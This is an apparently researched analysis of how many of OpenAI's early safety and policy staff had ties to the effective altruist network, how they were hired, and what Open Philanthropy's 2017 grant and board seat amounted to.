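She told Wiblin and Harris that she went partly because deep learning was on the rise, and she openly mentioned prestige and high pay. Many of her friends worried about the long-term effects of AI, so she thought she would go somewhere people were discussing it and "just sort of see what's up". Friends who worry about AI are not necessarily effective altruists, and she did not describe herself as one when explaining the move. Her grade at hiring is therefore "no public tie found".

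Her job at OpenAI came before her ties to the effective altruist network and helped draw her towards it. At OpenAI she was struck by how few people were thinking very seriously about the long term, and she began to steer her career towards it. She then worked at Google Brain on making machine-learning systems robust, and wrote a guide for engineers who wanted to move into AI safety. In January 2019 she joined Open Philanthropy's programme on AI risk, as Levine (2019) announced in *New Staff in Operations, Programs, and Research*. A list compiled today that gives Open Philanthropy as her affiliation could easily miscount her as part of the network that staffed OpenAI.

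### The other safety staff

Danny Hernandez had an institutional tie through Open Philanthropy, where he consulted before joining OpenAI. He was a data scientist at the video-streaming company Twitch when he became interested in forecasting, partly through two books and a workshop at the Center for Applied Rationality, a training organisation. Koehler, Wiblin and Harris (2020), in *Danny Hernandez on forecasting and the drivers of AI progress*, report that he then helped Open Philanthropy staff attach probabilities to their predictions about grants. People there told him that forecasting AI would be especially useful for someone like him to do, and he started doing it with them.

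OpenAI never advertised the job Hernandez took. He got it through an acquaintance who worked there, and they talked more and more often until that person became his manager. He joined the Foresight team, which measured trends in AI progress, a subject Open Philanthropy had suggested.

Olah is harder to grade. By 2012 or 2013 he knew Amodei well enough to have dinner with him and Karnofsky. Karnofsky told Olah that his plan to make free software for 3D printers was not valuable but was a good way to build skills. Later, at Google Brain, Olah tried to start a few conversations about effective altruism and thought people "were just confused by me". That suggests real interest, though he did not call himself a member. "Social" is the cautious grade, though "self-described" would be defensible.

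By the time Olah moved to OpenAI, he had a strong reputation for research on what happens inside neural networks, which would have given a laboratory good reason to hire him even if nobody there knew his friends. He wanted to build a group around his own approach, and he and his managers at Google agreed that Google was probably not the best place for it. He founded OpenAI's Clarity team and led it until December 2020.

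The evidence on Geoffrey Irving and Tom Brown is thinner. Amodei called Irving "my friend" in the 2017 interview while describing his work on theorem proving. Brown was a friend of Hernandez, and persuaded him to take online courses in machine learning and to read Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Brown himself came to OpenAI through Brockman, who advised him on what to learn before he eventually joined full time. Friendship with one person who has a stronger tie to effective altruism is a very weak tie, and reading Bostrom's book is not a tie.

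No public tie to effective altruism has turned up for Achiam, who was on the safety team in 2018, or for Tom Henighan, an experimental physicist on Foresight. But according to Hernandez, Henighan "got excited to apply to OpenAI because of an 80K podcast", meaning one from 80,000 Hours.

Daniela Amodei, Dario's sister, joined in 2018 as a manager, not a researcher. She had been an early employee of Stripe, where Brockman was chief technology officer, so she had at least two personal connections to OpenAI apart from any tie through the effective altruism movement. Her 2017 wedding page mentions being excited about effective altruism, which supports grading her tie to the movement as self-described. Her marriage to Karnofsky gave her a household tie as well. She left with her brother in late 2020 (Fortune, 2025).

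Beth Barnes, Jeffrey Wu, Nisan Stiennon and William Saunders also did alignment research at OpenAI. Their ties and how they were hired have not yet been established, so the table lists them as "ungraded" rather than "no public tie found".

| Name | Years at OpenAI | Grade at hiring | Source of tie | Route in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | About July 2016 to December 2020 | Institutional | Adviser to GiveWell by 2014 | At the founding dinner as an AI researcher; joined later from Google Brain |
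| Paul Christiano | 2017 to 2021 | Institutional | Advised Open Philanthropy | Probably through Amodei, his co-author |
| Daniel Ziegler | From about mid-2018 | Self-described | His account to Wiblin and Harris | Application and technical interview |
| Danny Hernandez | In post by May 2020 | Institutional | Consulted for Open Philanthropy, as he told Koehler and colleagues | Informal conversations with his future manager |
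| Daniela Amodei | 2018 to late 2020 | Self-described; also household | 2017 wedding page | Not established; her brother and Brockman were already there |
| Chris Olah | After July 2017 to December 2020 | Social, close to self-described | His account to 80,000 Hours | Moved from Google Brain to found a team |
| Geoffrey Irving | Until 2019 | Social | Amodei's remark to Wiblin | Not established |
| Tom Brown | From mid-2017 or earlier | Social at most | Friendship with Hernandez | Advice from Brockman, then a job |
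| Josh Achiam | In post by 2018 | No public tie found | None | Not established |
| Tom Henighan | In post by May 2020 | No public tie found | None | Applied after an 80,000 Hours podcast |
| Catherine Olsson | After leaving NYU in 2016; gone by November 2018 | No public tie found | Joined Open Philanthropy afterwards, according to Levine | Wrote to Brockman |
| Barnes, Wu, Stiennon, Saunders | Not established | Ungraded | Not established | Not established |

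### How big the teams were

Amodei and Christiano expected a third colleague to join them within weeks of the July 2017 interview. Amodei told Wiblin that "three or four people" at OpenAI were actively doing technical work on safety, which suggests that one or two people outside the team were helping. Brown, for example, was already at OpenAI and had just co-written a paper with Amodei and Christiano on learning from human feedback. Four people would have been about 7% of a staff of 55.

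Ziegler said that by autumn 2018 the team was "like six people", with a couple more about to join. It had grown enough to advertise for a general software engineer who needed no machine learning experience.

There is no headcount for 2020, but Hernandez described four teams in May of that year. Christiano led Reflection, which worked on training systems with human feedback. Clarity studied the insides of neural networks, Foresight measured progress, and another team worked on how a system can explore its surroundings without doing damage. Foresight had at least four members, Hernandez and three physicists. If the other teams had three to six members each, the total was roughly thirteen to twenty-two, though one large team could make this estimate too low.

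The total also depends on what counts as safety. OpenAI classified Foresight as a safety team, but much of the team's work was studying how AI systems improve with more computing power. Hernandez thought that better predictions made AI both safer and more capable, and that the two were hard to separate. Excluding Foresight would reduce the total by at least four people, including one with an institutional tie.

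### The cohort's share

In July 2017 both members of the safety team had strong ties to effective altruism, meaning institutional or self-described ones. In autumn 2018 at least three of about six members did: Amodei, Christiano and Ziegler. Achiam had no known tie. If the remaining two had strong ties, the share would have been five in six.

The table gives the best available list for the whole period. It has fourteen people, excluding Olsson, who was hired as a software engineer and not for safety work. Five of them (both Amodeis, Christiano, Ziegler and Hernandez) had strong ties when they joined. The share with strong ties is therefore between 36% (5 of 14), if none of the four ungraded people had them, and 64% (9 of 14), if all four did. Including the three people with social ties raises the range to between 57% and 86%, but this range is not very informative because almost everyone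 in a small field has a friend in it.

The list probably overstates the share of safety staff with strong ties. Several people are on it because 80,000 Hours interviewed them or a colleague mentioned them in one of those interviews, and 80,000 Hours looks for guests its audience will find interesting. Staff who never appeared on an effective altruist podcast may well have had fewer ties. If there were twenty-two safety staff in 2020, including all five people known to have strong ties, and nobody else had strong ties, the share would be 23%. A fair estimate is about two in five, though anything from a quarter to two-thirds is possible.

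This fits the statement in *Gods and Demons* that many of OpenAI's safety staff were early adherents of effective altruism, but does not support a claim that nearly all were. The share is also probably well above that in the wider field. Olah's colleagues at Google Brain, one of the best AI laboratories in the world, were confused when he talked about effective altruism. One person's memory of a few conversations is weak evidence, but it would be surprising if a third of that group had belonged to the movement.

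### How people got in

Friends and former co-authors were important to hiring from the beginning. *Concrete Problems* had six authors when it came out in June 2016. John Schulman was already at OpenAI by then, Amodei joined a month or so later, Christiano in 2017 and Olah after that. Researchers often find out whether they want to be colleagues by writing a paper together, and many laboratories recruit this way. These co-authors had also been meeting through effective altruism for years, so their professional and social ties overlapped.

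Brockman was a separate route into OpenAI. Olsson wrote to him, Brown took his advice on what to study, and Daniela Amodei had worked at the company where he was chief technology officer. These connections came from MIT and the start-up world, and would have existed without effective altruism.

Hernandez described how knowing a researcher could gradually lead to a job, which he had seen happen at OpenAI. A newcomer asks a researcher what to learn over the next three months and comes back when it is done. If the results are interesting, the researcher suggests a project, and they meet more often until the newcomer is more or less working for the researcher. Hernandez advised listeners to search their social networks for someone who could give advice on what to learn, or who knew someone who could. Such a person would have been easier to find for an effective altruist in San Francisco in 2017,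 who might have met one at a dinner party, than for an equally able engineer in Lagos, who would have had to write a persuasive email.

80,000 Hours reached people who had no such friends. Besides the appeal in Amodei's interview, listeners to the 2018 episode heard about the opening for a software engineer, whose tasks included building a website to collect human feedback and making experiments run faster. Olsson's written guide accompanied the episode. In the 2020 episode, listeners heard that Foresight was looking for research engineers, and Hernandez recommended Ziegler's path as a model. For about three years, then, a careers organisation from the movement advertised OpenAI's safety teams for free and explained how to pass the interview.

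Henighan is the only named recruit who can be traced to this channel with any confidence, though there may be others. In 2018 Wiblin asked listeners to report any career change that 80,000 Hours had prompted, because its donors wanted evidence of results. 80,000 Hours would probably have welcomed news of a new engineer at OpenAI, but the engineer might not have wanted the publicity.

The movement also offered money for retraining. Wiblin told the same listeners that the Effective Altruism Grants programme, when it next opened for applications, might cover their living costs while they prepared for a job in machine learning. This could have helped someone without savings a good deal, since Ziegler prepared for six weeks without a salary. But nobody in the table is known to have used such a grant, so there is no evidence that the programme brought anyone to OpenAI.

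Most of the remaining routes were ordinary for a research laboratory. Amodei said OpenAI recruited heavily from doctoral programmes because its staff knew many of the professors. It welcomed students with impressive first-author papers, and some people left a doctorate after a year or two, did an internship and stayed. Applicants had also come from Google's residency programme, a year of training in machine learning. By 2020 OpenAI had its own Fellows programme, which Hernandez described as the usual entry point for people with a technical doctorate in another subject who had been teaching themselves machine learning.

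### Did the network choose, or only supply?

There is good evidence that the network supplied applicants. Ziegler said effective altruism brought him to AI safety, Open Philanthropy steered Hernandez towards forecasting AI, and a podcast prompted Henighan to apply. The three were hired for different skills. Without the movement, Ziegler would probably have used his computer science degree for something else, and Hernandez might have stayed in business forecasting.

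It is harder to tell whether ties to the network also determined who was hired. The people doing the hiring were certainly part of it. Amodei was involved in safety hiring from early on, and by 2020 Christiano was leading one of the teams. They could have unintentionally favoured people like themselves.

Amodei told Wiblin that he looked for a very strong background in machine learning and a deep interest in AI safety. He insisted that OpenAI did not lower the technical standard for people who cared about safety. He recommended that listeners test themselves by taking a model from a recent paper, building it and getting it working quickly, which was close to the test OpenAI gave applicants. Friendships would be little help in passing such a test, and Ziegler would have had little reason to spend six weeks coding if belonging to the movement had been enough. Amodei also gave the example of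 Olah, who had dropped out of university, and said that someone without a degree had to show even more ability than other candidates.

Requiring an interest in safety could have favored effective altruists, since many people who had thought hard about the subject had encountered it through the movement. But Amodei defined that interest broadly. He said a candidate's vision of the future could be completely different from his own and need not involve AGI, as long as they cared about building machines that carry out what people want. He also thought that plenty of people in the AI community had that kind of passion, but that strong machine-learning talent was in short supply. If he was right, the technical requirements ruled out many more candidates than the interest in safety did. That would also explain why 80,000 Hours spent so much time on how to learn machine learning and comparatively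 little on persuading listeners that AI mattered.

This is Amodei's own description of how he hired, and few managers would admit to favoring their friends. The formal test also applied to only some of the routes into OpenAI. Hernandez had no job description to meet, and much depended on whether someone at OpenAI already thought he was worth talking to. Brockman was guiding Brown before Brown was ready for the job. If personal connections changed who was hired, they probably did so at this earlier stage, by affecting who got advice and encouragement while they were still learning. Some of those connections came through effective altruism and others through Brockman, who was giving similar help to people from MIT and Silicon Valley.

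Most likely, the network brought in many of the applicants and had some influence over which of them were ready to be hired, while technical ability decided most of the formal applications. Showing more than this would require comparing candidates who had similar test results but differed in whether they knew the team, using records that only OpenAI could have kept.

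## Policy staff: their ties and how they were hired

OpenAI's policy work began in 2016 as part of Jack Clark's job. Clark, a journalist, joined to run strategy and communications, and a team of researchers formed around him over the next three years. Some of them had been effective altruists long before they joined, and some had worked at FHI. Amodei's team could ask an engineer for working code, but a policy team has no equivalent test, so it mattered more who already knew a candidate's work and thought well of it.

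As with the safety researchers, the grades describe each person's ties at the time of hiring.

### Jack Clark

Clark's background matters more than the others' because he managed the team and described what it looked for. He came from journalism rather than effective altruism, so ties to the movement among the team's members are less likely to simply reflect his own friends and tastes.

Roush (2016) reported in *Ex-Bloomberg reporter joins artificial intelligence company* that Clark had left Bloomberg News the week before to become OpenAI's strategy and communications director, a job that also included policy and community outreach. He had recently covered Google and AI at Bloomberg, and before that he had covered data systems and cloud networks for The Register, a technology news site.

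Clark described the move in *Building Anthropic*, a recorded conversation among Anthropic's founders. In 2014 he was drawing graphs of progress in image recognition and trying to get stories about them published. In 2015 he failed to persuade Bloomberg to run a story on Nvidia, although AI papers had all started to mention the kind of chip it made. In 2016 he asked Bloomberg to make him its full-time AI reporter and double his salary, knowing it would refuse. He thought about it overnight and resigned. He still has emails from people who told him that resigning was the worst mistake of his life.

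A message Clark wrote to a colleague on 2 August 2016 supports this account. He wrote that "AI is more important than anything else", so he had decided to optimise for it. Weisenthal and Alloway (2026) read the message out in *Anthropic's Co-Founder and Top Economist on Doing Research at the AI Frontier*. An effective altruist could have written it, but so could anyone who had spent two years plotting the progress of AI and believed what the graphs showed.

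Clark did know one member of the network, Dario Amodei, whom he met in 2015 when he tried to interview him at a conference. Clark later wrote a story about *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Amodei joined OpenAI about a month before Clark did. The timing would fit a recommendation from Amodei, but Clark's account of resigning doesn't mention one, and technology reporters meet many researchers. It is unclear whether Clark had any other tie to effective altruism by 2016, so he stays ungraded.

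He still had the same title when he testified to Congress in April 2018, and had become policy director by February 2019. The people with well-documented ties joined him from 2018 onwards, so the team did not start as an outpost of FHI, though it may have come to resemble one more as it grew.

### Miles Brundage

Brundage has the clearest institutional tie. He writes on his website that he was a research fellow at FHI from 2016 to 2018, then worked at OpenAI until 2024, first as a research scientist on the policy team and later as head of policy research. The participant biographies in the Future of Life Institute's *Beneficial AGI* (2019), from a conference that January in Puerto Rico, describe him as new to OpenAI and still a research associate at FHI.

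Brundage had broader experience outside the network than most people in it. According to *Dr. Miles Brundage*, a profile by the think tank CNAS, he worked at the US Department of Energy's agency for advanced energy research before starting a doctorate at Arizona State University on the human and social dimensions of science and technology. From 2018 he also sat on the ethics board of Axon, which sells equipment to police forces, and advised on AI in policing.

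How OpenAI recruited Brundage is not established, but he had already worked with its staff. He was the first author of the February 2018 report on malicious uses of AI, which Clark described in testimony that April as work OpenAI had done with a wide set of partners. Brundage moved to OpenAI later that year. The joint work also served as a trial, as *Concrete Problems* had, and it was an especially good trial for a policy researcher because writing reports is much of the job.

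This partly supports the talent view. OpenAI was hiring someone whose work it had seen first-hand, and would have had good reason to want him whatever he thought of effective altruism. But FHI had employed him while he did that work, and in 2016 few other institutions would have paid a doctoral student to think full time about the governance of advanced AI.

### Amanda Askell

Askell, a philosopher, was involved in effective altruism before the movement had that name. She writes in *About Me* that she has been involved "since around 2010" and is a member of Giving What We Can. She wrote this after leaving OpenAI, but she was the 67th person to sign the Giving What We Can pledge, which fits an early date. Her tie is graded as self-described.

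She took a postgraduate degree in philosophy at Oxford and then a doctorate at New York University. Her thesis was on infinite ethics, the problem of how to compare outcomes if the universe contains infinitely many people, so that adding up their wellbeing gives no usable answer. By January 2019 she was working on AI policy at OpenAI, focusing on how AI developers compete and cooperate.

Askell also did technical safety work. She worked on how to find and train good judges for debate, a safety proposal in which AI systems argue with each other in front of a human judge. She also measured human performance on tasks so that AI results could be compared with it. OpenAI's safety and policy staff were therefore less separate than listing them separately implies.

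How she got the job is not established either. A company that wanted an ordinary policy team would have looked for former lobbyists and congressional aides. Hiring an expert on infinite ethics makes more sense if someone at OpenAI already thought that questions about the very long run were relevant to its business. That person need not have been an effective altruist, since many of Amodei's colleagues were thinking about AGI in 2017, but people who stress the network's influence would expect this kind of hire.

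### Cullen O'Keefe

Effective altruists helped O'Keefe at almost every step towards OpenAI, and he described the steps himself while he was working there.

As an undergraduate at the University of Michigan, O'Keefe put most of his energy into social justice. He was also a research assistant to a philosophy professor who included a unit on effective altruism in her environmental ethics course. That led him to put *Doing Good Better*, MacAskill's introduction to the movement, on his reading list. He read it in December 2016, halfway through his first year at Harvard Law School, and was convinced almost immediately. He joined the law school's effective altruism group and later led both it and the group for Harvard's graduate schools.

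80,000 Hours then accepted O'Keefe for coaching, and in the summer of 2018 he interned at FHI, whose governance programme was just starting to take interns. The internship was a career risk because most American law students spend the summer after their second year at the firm that will hire them when they graduate. He put the starting salary at commercial firms at $190,000. He had also spent his first summer on public-interest work. If he had then failed to find work in AI policy, firms would have guessed from those two summers that he would leave them as soon as he could.

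At FHI he found that he was good at the research. He graduated in May 2019, started as a research scientist on OpenAI's policy team in August, and remained an affiliate of GovAI. When a reader asked whether to try to influence companies or governments, he said that industry was "more nimble and easier to persuade than government", which is much of the case for influencing companies from inside.

O'Keefe is a "thick" member of the movement by Ó hÉigeartaigh's definition. He belonged to three giving organisations, and said that if he hadn't been working on AI policy, he might have sought a grant to do legal work for other effective altruists, such as drafting wills that leave money to the movement's charities.

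He wrote that he "got lucky in many many ways" in his career, and gave as examples that 80,000 Hours had accepted him, that he had turned out to suit the work, and that he was in law school when the internships began. An equally able student two years ahead of him would have graduated before then.

He also said that far more people wanted to enter the field than existing researchers could supervise. He thought the skills it needed were hard to describe or measure except by letting people try the work, and he expected that good general credentials would not be enough on their own. If he was right, a place at FHI was scarce and valuable, and whoever chose the interns had some influence over whom OpenAI could hire a year or two later.

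### What Clark looked for

O'Keefe had no part in hiring, so he answered a reader's question about what OpenAI valued in applicants by passing on an explanation from Clark. The team wanted people with an "idiosyncratic specialism" and a verifiable interest in the technical side of AI. Its members' specialisms at the time included the long-term ethics of transformative AI, the geopolitics of computing power, the representation of different groups in systems that generate text or images, and attacking systems to find security weaknesses. Clark was as happy to hire someone with industry experience and no degree as someone with a doctorate, but he called technical familiarity a prerequisite because policy staff worked alongside technical teams on projects such as the language model GPT-2.

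These criteria don't include belonging to effective altruism or believing that AI might cause a catastrophe. Only the first specialism obviously comes from FHI's circle. The third is close to what AI ethics researchers accuse the safety community of neglecting, so at least one person at OpenAI was working on a present harm. Clark was describing his team to potential applicants and probably wanted to sound open-minded, but he could hardly have invented the colleagues.

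The technical requirement seems to have been looser for policy staff than for engineers. O'Keefe had trained as a lawyer, and five months into the job he wished he knew more machine learning and was using many of OpenAI's study days, called "Learning Days", to improve. Ziegler would not have got onto the safety team with that level of machine learning knowledge.

Clark's other criterion left a lot to judgement, since most experts have a specialism and a manager has to decide whether it is useful to an AI laboratory. A lawyer who had spent ten years on shipping insurance might know a lot about pricing rare disasters, but she would have had to persuade Clark that this mattered. A former FHI intern, by contrast, would arrive with a paper on AI that someone at OpenAI had perhaps already read.

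### The other policy staff

Michael Page was OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser before he moved to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. According to CSET's profile, *Michael Page*, he had earlier clerked for a federal appeals judge, worked for the Washington law firm Williams & Connolly, and been a staff attorney at the litigation arm of Public Citizen, a consumer-rights organisation. No public tie to effective altruism from before his time at OpenAI has turned up. This finding is tentative because the profile moves straight from litigation to AI, and a tie would most likely date from the period in between.

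After he left CSET, Open Philanthropy recommended a $52,500 grant to support him while he did short projects and explored his options. The Org's *Page Hedley* appears to describe the same man under another name, since it lists the same posts at OpenAI and CSET. It also lists a later post running the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors close to the movement. A list that ignored the dates of these later ties would count him, like Olsson, as someone the network had sent to OpenAI.

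Jade Leung's institutional tie is strong, but she may fall outside the period, because it is not established when she started at OpenAI. In January 2019 she was head of research and partnerships at GovAI, which, according to GovAI, she had helped to found and lead. She was also writing a doctorate at Oxford on the geopolitics of AI. She later became OpenAI's governance lead, and 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* lists her as the current chief technology officer of the UK government's AI Security Institute.

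By January 2019, Gillian Hadfield was a senior policy adviser to OpenAI and held a chair in law at the University of Toronto. She had spent the previous seventeen years as a professor at the University of Southern California. The conference biography that lists these posts also lists her as an affiliate of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, a safety research centre, but mentions no post at an effective altruist organisation, an Oxford institute or Open Philanthropy.

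Girish Sastry, Irene Solaiman and Gretchen Krueger also worked on policy at OpenAI in these years. Their ties and how they were hired have not been established, so they are ungraded.

| Name | Years at OpenAI | Grade at hiring | Source of tie | Route in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jack Clark | From August or September 2016; left to co-found Anthropic | Ungraded | Had met Amodei as a reporter | From Bloomberg News; how he got the post is not established |
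| Miles Brundage | 2018 to 2024 | Institutional | FHI research fellow, 2016 to 2018 | Not established; had already worked with OpenAI staff on a report |
| Amanda Askell | In post by January 2019; later at Anthropic | Self-described | Her website; Giving What We Can pledge | Not established |
| Cullen O'Keefe | From August 2019 | Self-described; also institutional | His own account; FHI internship | 80,000 Hours coaching, then FHI, then OpenAI |
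| Michael Page | Before his time at CSET | No public tie found | Open Philanthropy grant came later | Not established |
| Jade Leung | After January 2019; may fall outside the period | Institutional | Helped to found and lead GovAI | Not established |
| Gillian Hadfield | Adviser by January 2019 | No public tie found | None | Not established |
| Sastry, Solaiman, Krueger | Not established | Ungraded | Not established | Not established |

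### The share with strong ties

The table has eight policy staff, excluding Leung, because of her dates, and Hadfield, a professor who advised from outside. Three of the eight (38%) had strong ties when they joined: Brundage, Askell and O'Keefe. If all four ungraded people also had strong ties, the share would be 88%.

The range is too wide to support strong conclusions. If one more of the four had a strong tie, the share would be half, which is a reasonable guess and a little above the two in five estimated for safety researchers. With only eight people, grading one person differently could easily account for the difference between the two teams. The list also has the same bias as the one for the safety teams, since Brundage, Askell and Clark appeared on the 80,000 Hours podcast and O'Keefe answered questions on the movement's forum.

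All three strong ties belong to people who seem to have joined in 2018 or 2019, after FHI had set up its governance programme and 80,000 Hours had begun publishing guides to AI policy careers. In 2016 the network had hardly any trained policy researchers.

### What the team did

O'Keefe divided the team's work into internal advocacy, research for outsiders, and advocacy to governments and other companies. In his first five months he did mostly the first two.

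Internal advocacy meant helping OpenAI meet its own policy goals. O'Keefe looked for areas of law that would shape an AI developer's dealings with rival developers, governments, consumers and AI systems themselves, and then for unusual cases that existing law had not anticipated. He worked these out with technical staff so that OpenAI could deal with them in advance. For example, if two laboratories agreed to delay a dangerous product until they had tested it, a regulator might treat the agreement as a cartel under competition law. Asked what he would tell a president or an influential member of Congress, O'Keefe suggested an explicit exemption for cooperation on AI safety.

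He researched much as an academic would, reading the literature, drafting papers, asking for comments and talking things over with colleagues. He found internal meetings especially exciting because they would make his conclusions technically well informed.

Clark did much of the outside advocacy. In a February 2019 episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, *Askell, Brundage & Clark on whether policy has a hope*, he called himself a translator and said he spent maybe half his time talking to people, especially policymakers. Technology companies usually sent someone who understood politics to talk to officials and kept the people who understood the technology at head office. Clark thought this left both sides badly informed. He could tell officials where AI was likely to go over the next four or five years, which he said they rarely heard explained coherently.

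In *Written Testimony of Jack Clark*, submitted to a House subcommittee, Clark (2018) asked for ethical norms worked out jointly by developers and government, more money for universities and retraining, and public measurement of AI progress. He supported the request for university funding with figures from Berkeley, which admitted 13 of 474 applicants for AI doctorates in 2011 and 46 of 2,229 in 2018. He also offered to run a workshop in Washington on the misuse of AI, and wondered whether Congress should revive its Office of Technology Assessment, which closed in 1995.

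Clark said very little about extinction in his testimony to Congress. His examples of harm included faked pornographic videos and cleaning robots converted to carry bombs, and he praised AI Now, a research institute that works with communities affected by automated decisions. A witness before Congress picks subjects that members will recognise, so the testimony is a poor guide to what worried him most. But Brundage made a similar point to 80,000 Hours, whose audience is interested in effective altruism. He called the distinction between short-term and long-term issues "super overblown", and admitted that he had helped to spread it in an article for the organisation.

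O'Keefe's position was more mixed. He listed disinformation, cybersecurity and the automation of government systems among the issues that mattered in both the near and long term. But when a reader suggested ranking near-term issues by importance, he replied that, for an effective altruist, their long-term effects might dominate. Someone who thinks this way might stop working on disinformation if another problem came to look more important for the distant future. Hao's complaint about a narrow circle therefore applies to the policy team to some extent, but less than to a safety team that worked mainly on future systems.

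### Training ground, credential or referral

FHI and its governance programme could have helped people into OpenAI by teaching them the work, giving them a respected affiliation, or introducing them to someone who would recommend them. Teaching would have enlarged the field, while introductions would mostly have determined which existing candidates got the jobs.

The evidence is strongest for training. O'Keefe was unsure whether he could do AI policy research when he arrived at FHI, and he learned there that he could. Brundage had two years there to build a body of work. On the technical side, William Saunders, one of the safety researchers left ungraded earlier, had interned at FHI on safe reinforcement learning, according to the biographies from the 2019 conference. That gives him an institutional tie and raises the number of safety researchers with strong ties from five to six of fourteen.

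Askell is the exception. She had been an effective altruist for longer than any of the others, but she trained at universities, and her biographies list no post at an Oxford institute. The institutes were therefore not the only way into OpenAI for effective altruists.

The idea that FHI's name got people hired is harder to reconcile with the statements of O'Keefe, who thought that credentials needed evidence of ability behind them, and Clark, who said that he didn't require a degree. Neither statement rules it out, because employers often believe that they judge work on its merits while giving a closer reading to papers from places they respect.

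Brundage could plausibly have recommended O'Keefe to Clark, but there is no evidence that he did. O'Keefe interned at FHI in the summer of 2018, and Brundage left FHI for OpenAI the same year but kept an association with the institute. By the time O'Keefe graduated, Brundage was on the team he wanted to join, and a recommendation would have been natural and proper.

Clark had a looser connection to FHI. By early 2019 Matthew van der Merwe was writing the policy section of Clark's weekly newsletter, *Import AI*, and Clark told 80,000 Hours that he believed van der Merwe was with FHI. Since Clark was unsure of van der Merwe's affiliation, he was probably not taking instructions from the institute, though he would still have heard about its people.

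Daniela Amodei, who described her own tie to effective altruism, was head of people operations at OpenAI in January 2019. That job often includes recruitment, but there is no evidence that she chose any of the policy staff. In the conversation among Anthropic's founders, she recalled recommending her brother to Brockman, her former boss at Stripe. She told Brockman that her brother was the smartest person she knew and that OpenAI would be lucky to get him. Nobody has given a comparable account of how Brundage, Askell or O'Keefe were hired.

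OpenAI's hiring records would be the most direct evidence, since they might show who recommended each applicant and how far the unsuccessful ones got. Outsiders could learn something from the careers of FHI's other governance interns. Suppose ten of them applied to OpenAI, where former colleagues worked, and ten equally good ones applied to a government agency where nobody knew them. If both groups did well, training or reputation would be the more likely explanation. If only the OpenAI group did well, referrals would be more likely. To separate training from reputation, an employer would have to read work samples with the names and institutions removed. If the interns had learned useful skills at FHI, their samples should still be better than those of applicants with similar degrees who had never been there.

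## The Open Philanthropy grant and board seat

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy agreed to give OpenAI $30 million over three years. As part of the deal, Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, would join OpenAI's board and oversee its safety and governance work with one other director. The seat gave a member of the effective altruist network a vote on the board, while most of the network's other ties to OpenAI were friendships, podcasts and past jobs.

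People who have quoted Open Philanthropy's announcement in later debates say that OpenAI made first contact, asking about money for safety research, and that Open Philanthropy responded by proposing the grant.

In June 2015, six months before OpenAI's launch, Sam Altman had already suggested to Elon Musk that five people should govern the new laboratory: the two of them, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and Open Philanthropy's main backer, Dustin Moskovitz. Musk replied, "Agree on all." The email became public because Musk later sued OpenAI, Altman and Greg Brockman, accusing them of abandoning the nonprofit's mission. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) summarises the email and other trial exhibits.

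### The size of the grant

ProPublica's *Openai Inc* collects the nonprofit's tax filings, which show how much Open Philanthropy's $10 million a year mattered to OpenAI. The table compares that amount with Musk's donations.

| Year | OpenAI's spending | $10 million as a share of spending | Musk's gifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $11.2 million | No grant yet | $15.4 million |
| 2017 | $28.7 million | 35% | $16 million |
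| 2018 | $51.5 million | 19% | About $6.6 million in 2018 and all later years |

In 2017, $10 million would have paid about two-thirds of OpenAI's salaries. The comparison stops at 2018 because OpenAI moved most of its work into a new company in 2019.

The shares assume three equal payments, which may be wrong. In *Schedule O*, the notes to its 2018 filing, the OpenAI nonprofit recorded a $20 million gift that an unnamed donor had pledged in 2017 and paid in 2018. Open Philanthropy's last two payments would have totaled exactly $20 million, but the gift could have come from someone else. If the donor was Open Philanthropy, it covered 39% of OpenAI's spending in 2018, not 19%.

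Musk once claimed to have given OpenAI about $100 million, but under oath he put the figure at $38 million "in strict monetary terms", according to KTVU's *Live updates* from the trial. Open Philanthropy's $30 million was 79% of that. Musk gave $5 million a quarter until the middle of 2017. After that he mainly paid the rent on OpenAI's building, which that year was $175,000 a month, or $2.1 million a year. Within months of making its grant, Open Philanthropy was giving nearly five times as much per year as Musk.

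The filings show contributions of $133 million from 2016 to 2020. Open Philanthropy supplied a little under a quarter of this total. The total fits OpenAI's statement, reported in Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for profit business* (2024), that it raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors.

The grant was large for OpenAI in early 2017 but small for the laboratory its founders wanted. By August, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever hoped to start by raising much more than $100 million, because they thought the data centre alone would cost that much. Shivon Zilis, who acted as Musk's link with OpenAI, described their hopes in a message included in the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. If Brockman and Sutskever succeeded, any influence Open Philanthropy had as a donor would shrink quickly.

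### What one director could do

OpenAI's bylaws took effect in January 2016 and are attached to the *Initial Registration Form* (2017) it filed with California. They allowed up to seven directors with one vote each, and decisions required a majority of those at a valid meeting. The other directors could outvote Karnofsky on anything. They also elected the board every year and could remove any director at any time without giving a reason.

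The bylaws did not reserve a board seat for a donor, so unless Open Philanthropy had a separate agreement, it had no legal right to keep Karnofsky on the board or choose his successor. Its leverage was whatever part of the grant it had not yet paid.

As a director, Karnofsky could inspect OpenAI's books and records for any purpose connected with his role. The board could act without a meeting only if every director agreed in writing, so by refusing he could force the others to meet and discuss ordinary business. He needed one other director to join him in calling a special meeting.

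His shared oversight of safety may have given him more power than his vote did. The bylaws let a majority of the board set up a committee, even one with a single member, and give it nearly all the board's authority. A safety committee of that kind could have stopped a project. No public document shows that the board created one, and the identity of the other overseeing director is not established.

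In November 2015 Altman told Musk that the bylaws would require the board's consent before OpenAI released any technology that might endanger humanity. The bylaws the founders adopted two months later contain no such rule, though the board had authority over everything OpenAI did and could still have blocked a release.

### Karnofsky, McCauley and Toner

The tax filings for 2017 through 2021 all list Karnofsky as an unpaid director. The date he joined is unclear. The registration form, which reached California in late August 2017, lists only Musk, Altman and Chris Clark, the chief operating officer, as directors, but it may have been out of date.

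Karnofsky had one vote among about five in 2017, and it counted for less each time the board grew. Musk resigned on 21 February 2018, and that year's filing lists three new directors: Adam D'Angelo, Sue Yoon and Tasha McCauley. Reid Hoffman is listed from 2019 and Zilis from 2020. OpenAI's *Form 990* for 2020 lists eight voting directors, four of them independent, so the directors must have changed the limit of seven by then.

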